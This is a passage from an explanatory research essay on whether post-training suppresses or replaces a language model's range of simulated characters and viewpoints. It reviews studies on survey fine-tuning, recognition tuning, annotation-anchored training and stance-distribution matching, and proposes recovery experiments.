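Fifty letters contain far too little to teach a network what teenagers know, care about and get wrong. If training on them is enough to restore a teenage character, most of that knowledge must come from pre-training. But a small dataset can also fix a shallower problem. If the chat model merely puts too much probability on its first choice, a few dozen examples with varied answers may correct that and raise its variety score without restoring any character.

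Recovery would be stronger evidence if it extended to characters absent from the new data. Suppose training on teenagers' letters also makes the councillor as harsh as she was in the base model. The letters can't have taught the model how harsh councillors are, so the training must have undone something that affected both characters.

Researchers should also give the base model the same training. If the chat model needs 500 letters to reach a standard that its base reaches with 50, post-training has damaged something that further training has to rebuild. If both need 50, it probably has not. Equal results after a lot of training mean less, because enough data could teach either model the skill from scratch. A network that had never seen a teenager's writing would show how much training that takes, but none of the experiments below includes one.

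### The same survey training for a base model and a chat model

Suh and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B in the same way, using 3,229 questions from Pew polls. Each prompt named one of 22 groups, such as Protestants or people living in the South, and training moved the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards the share of that group that had chosen each answer. They then tested both models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real ones, where lower is better.

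| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

On the Pew questions, the chat model almost caught up with the base model. On the General Social Survey, it closed 85 per cent of its original gap, but its error was still 22 per cent higher than the base model's. Something that helped the base model with an unfamiliar survey was therefore either missing from the chat model or harder to elicit.

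Most of the chat model's improvement could have come without any knowledge of people's opinions. Before the survey training, the model did much worse than a uniform guess because it put most of its probability on one letter, such as A. Spreading its probability evenly would have cut its error on the Pew questions from 0.308 to 0.178, which is about two-thirds of the total improvement. On the General Social Survey, the share is about three-quarters.

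The remaining improvement does need such knowledge, but it may not be a recovery. Before the survey training, the base model was also barely better than a uniform guess, and naming a group in the prompt did not make its answers resemble that group's. The base model therefore showed little ability to simulate groups with these prompts, so post-training had little to remove. During the survey training, both models either acquired this ability or learned to use knowledge they already had.

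Some evidence supports the second possibility, though it comes only from the base model. None of the 22 groups in the training data was an age group, yet the model's error for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096 after training. Across all the groups missing from the training data, training closed 43 per cent of the gap between the model's error and the unavoidable sampling error, compared with 47 per cent for the groups it had trained on. Much of this improvement could come from predicting Americans in general more accurately. But Suh and colleagues also found that, after training, the model's answers for one age group were closer to those of neighbouring age groups than to those of distant ones, as real people's answers are. The survey data did not show the model how young and old people differ, so it most likely learned this in pre-training.

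The speed of learning is less clear evidence. A quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 per cent of the total improvement in three base models, which suggests that they learned quickly. But that quarter contains more than 17,000 pairs of a group and a question, and the error kept falling as the researchers added more data. They estimate that another base model, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times the full dataset to reach an error of 0.07, compared with 0.031 for a fresh sample of real people. If the training were only releasing an existing ability, the error would probably level off sooner.

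Both Llama 2 models date from 2023. Current chat models have usually had much more post-training, so they might recover less of their character range, or recover it more slowly.

### Recovering a lost viewpoint from yes-or-no facts

Dierking and colleagues achieved the fastest recovery. They first trained Llama-3.1 towards one side of a cultural value until it could hardly follow an instruction to take the other side. They then trained the same model only on recognition questions, which ask which of two actions fits a stated principle, and never told it to adopt the principle.

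| Share of unseen questions (%) | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognises both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Chooses the trained side by default | about 50 | 100 | 90 |

Recognition and steerability both passed 90 per cent after a small number of updates, although the full runs lasted about 2,600 to 3,000 updates. Recovery was about as good on the held-out subjects, work and family, as on the subjects used in training.

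Each run reused the 250 or so questions from the one-sided training, with four prompts per question, one for each combination of principle and answer order. All four correct answers follow from which action belongs to which side, so the labels contain only about 250 bits of information. That is far too little to teach a network what collectivism implies for a family quarrel or a dispute at work. The one-sided training must have left this knowledge in place and made the model stop using it.

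The model may have relearned something quite simple, which is to read the principle in the prompt. The recognition and steering prompts both contain a principle, a question and two actions, and the right answer in both is the action that fits the principle. After one-sided training had rewarded the model for choosing the same side every time, recognition tuning rewarded it for reading the principle again. Dierking and colleagues caution that the improvement in steering may partly reflect transfer between two similarly worded tasks. This explanation is less complete because the model also did better on free-text answers. When told to take a side in its own words, it scored 6.63 out of 7 for following the instruction, compared with 6.28 before any of the training.

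The experiment is weaker evidence about characters who are absent from the new data. The topics were new, but the recognition prompts described both sides of the value, so the training included the lost viewpoint. The researchers tuned a separate model for each value. If they had first trained one model to be one-sided about both values, they could have tested whether recognition tuning on individualism also restores a lost tolerance for uncertainty.

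On the political survey questions, the tuned models ended up better than the originals. Recognition tuning raised steerability from 31 to 66 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the original model, and raised recognition from 33 to 64 per cent. The tuning must have done more than restore what one-sided training took away, because the original model never performed that well. The original model may have had the knowledge without being able to apply it to these prompts, or the tuned model may have learned something about the two parties from the 345 labelled questions.

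Recognition tuning also made the models less reliable. The judge rejected 13 per cent of the free-text answers as malformed, and 79 per cent in one of the twelve runs. In seven runs, the final model gave less than a fifth of its next-token probability to the two answer letters in the multiple-choice test. The five runs without this problem had the same average steerability, 95 per cent. The trained default usually persisted, but in one run the share of questions on which the model chose the trained side fell to 35 per cent.

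### Keeping range from the start

Another approach is to prevent the loss. Springer and colleagues separate what a text is about from how well it answers the prompt, and try to let post-training change only the second. In their method, annotation-anchored training, a language model writes short tags for each pre-training passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it, and the network learns to predict the tags followed by the passage. In supervised fine-tuning, the network sees tags for each answer but is not trained to predict them. It learns to write a good answer given the tags, while the way it chooses tags stays roughly the same as after pre-training. When a user asks for a story, the network first writes some tags and then a story to match.

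If $z$ stands for the tags, the aim is a model in which

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q^*(y \mid x, z),$$

where $R$ is the choice of tags learned in pre-training and $Q^*$ is the way of answering learned in post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces both parts. If most of its example stories concern kind girls in villages, the model learns to write well and also to write about kind girls in villages.

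The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of the attributes in their stories. At the largest size, the base model scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the anchored model 8.30, so anchoring avoided about 85 per cent of the loss. It avoided about 73 per cent at the smallest size and 56 per cent at the middle one. When the largest anchored model had to answer without writing tags first, it scored only 7.01, close to the ordinary fine-tuned model. Its range had clearly survived in the network but was missing from its direct answers, as the suppression view holds. However, the researchers had used pre-training to build in a way of recovering that range.

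One of their experiments tests character range more directly. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 synthetic stories, each labelled with one of 8, 12 or 23 personas. With ordinary fine-tuning, fewer personas in the data meant less variety of persona in the output. The anchored model's variety hardly changed. This supports the idea that uniform training answers cause narrowing, since the task and the number of stories stayed the same. But another model assigned the persona labels, and no readers judged whether the personas had different voices. The tags in the main experiments describe subject matter, so a teacher and a teenager could write about the same library and get identical tags.

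The method barely affects scores on standard tests. The largest anchored model averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 62.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The greater drawback is in pre-training, where a 30-billion-parameter model has to tag the documents and the tags replace some ordinary text. Applying the same fine-tuning to models pre-trained without tags produced about as much variety as ordinary fine-tuning, so developers can't use the method to repair an existing chat model. It is also unclear whether the protected range would survive preference training or reinforcement learning, because the experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning.

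### Training on many possible answers

A model can be trained on the range of answers people give. Suh and colleagues trained one copy of their base model on the share of each group that chose each answer, and its error on the Pew questions fell from 0.173 to 0.106. For a copy trained only on each group's most popular answer, the error fell only to 0.163. Standard preference training has a similar weakness, because its data show which answer wins but not how many people would have given the other one.

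Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' method, trains a model on tasks with many valid answers, where earlier examples in the prompt show which person or source to imitate. On tasks from data sources not used in training, the tuned models gave the real answers higher probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was unchanged in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2, so the gain came mostly from better probability estimates. For longer text, the tuned models matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1.

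These figures show that post-training does not have to make a model less steerable than its base. They can't show whether the further training released a range the model still had or taught it again, because the model was trained on the same skill that the test measures, even if the people and subjects are new. They also measure only prediction, so they don't show whether the method makes ordinary answers worse.

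Other researchers have changed preference training to encourage diversity. Some methods reward unusual answers, and others try to preserve the base model's spread of answers. In Yao and colleagues' Group Distributional Preference Optimization, as Dierking and colleagues describe it, the model first draws a belief from a target distribution and then writes an answer that fits it. This requires training answers labelled with beliefs, which most preference datasets lack. Methods that only reward difference are limited for simulating people because they do not train the model to produce each view as often as the public holds it.

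### Setting the share of each view

Dierking and colleagues' own proposal, *stance-distribution matching*, lets the developer set those shares. The developer might decide that half of a model's answers about the library should favour closing it and half should oppose it. Training then rewards good answers as usual, penalises drift from the reference model as usual, and adds a penalty when the shares of the two views move away from the target. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, it maximises

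$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p$ gives the share of the model's answers that express each view, $q$ gives the target shares and $\gamma$ is the weight of the new penalty.

For a single prompt, the best policy mixes the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce with the target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

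Suppose ordinary RLHF would make 99 per cent of the letters oppose closure. With an even target and equal weights for the two penalties, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the share of opposing letters falls to 91 per cent. If $\gamma$ is nine times $\beta$, the share falls to 61 per cent.

The researchers also prove that, at this optimum, the answers within each view have exactly the distribution that ordinary RLHF would give them. This helps a developer who wants to preserve quality, but it means the method can't restore a voice. There would be more letters in favour of closing the library, but they would be as mild and as similar to each other as before. On the earlier tests of recovery, the method improves proportion but not fidelity.

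The practical version is less strict than the formula because it compares the target with the shares pooled over all relevant questions. A model can therefore satisfy it by always supporting closing the library and always opposing closing the swimming pool.

Dierking and colleagues report two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and call their evaluation preliminary. In one, they rewarded answers that favour achievement and set a target for attitudes to authority. The probability of choosing achievement by default rose from 43 to 97 per cent, while the divergence from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, they rewarded indulgence, and the divergence from the target on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions in the second run involved both values, so the reward and the target conflicted. The weights used in both runs would give an $\alpha$ of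 about 0.99, which should bring the shares very close to the target. They remained some way off, which suggests that training stopped short of the optimum, though the formula doesn't strictly apply to pooled shares.

The same language model judged the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement could come from learning how that judge scores answers. The probability that the models gave to the answer letters in a multiple-choice test also fell, from 89 to 57 per cent in the second run, a sign that the way they respond had drifted. The researchers leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability to future work.

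### What fast recovery supports

Recognition tuning gives the best evidence here that a viewpoint can become almost impossible to elicit while the network keeps most of what it needs to express that viewpoint. This fits the suppression view well. It counts against the version of the replacement view in which the other characters are gone, because relearning them should then be slow.

Quick recovery is also consistent with the view that the assistant performs every other voice. An assistant that knows what collectivists think only needs to learn to act on that knowledge when asked, which should also be quick. The tuned model still chose its trained side 90 per cent of the time by default and could argue for either side on request. A network with two separate characters might behave this way, but so might a single speaker who has firm opinions and has learned to argue against them.

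Another problem with using retraining as a test is that it alters the network being tested. In the *AI 2027* scenario, training fixes the input that selects which author the network simulates. If a few hundred updates can change that input again, recovery will be fast even though no prompt could bring back the other authors before retraining. The assistant would then have really replaced them, but the replacement would be easy to reverse. Users, who can't retrain the model, would have lost those voices, while a developer with access to the weights could quickly restore them.

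A better experiment would test whether the assistant's traits persist after the recovery. Researchers could fine-tune a chat model and its base on 50, 500 and 5,000 teenagers' letters, then ask both models for letters by the teacher and the councillor, who do not appear in the data. They could also have the teenager toss a coin partway through a letter to decide between a chore the assistant would like and one it would not. If the councillor regained her harshness after 50 letters and the coin picked each chore about equally often, the training would have recovered characters with some independence from the assistant. If the teenager's slang was perfect but the coin still favoured the chore the assistant would like, the training would have restored the voice without removing the assistant's preferences.
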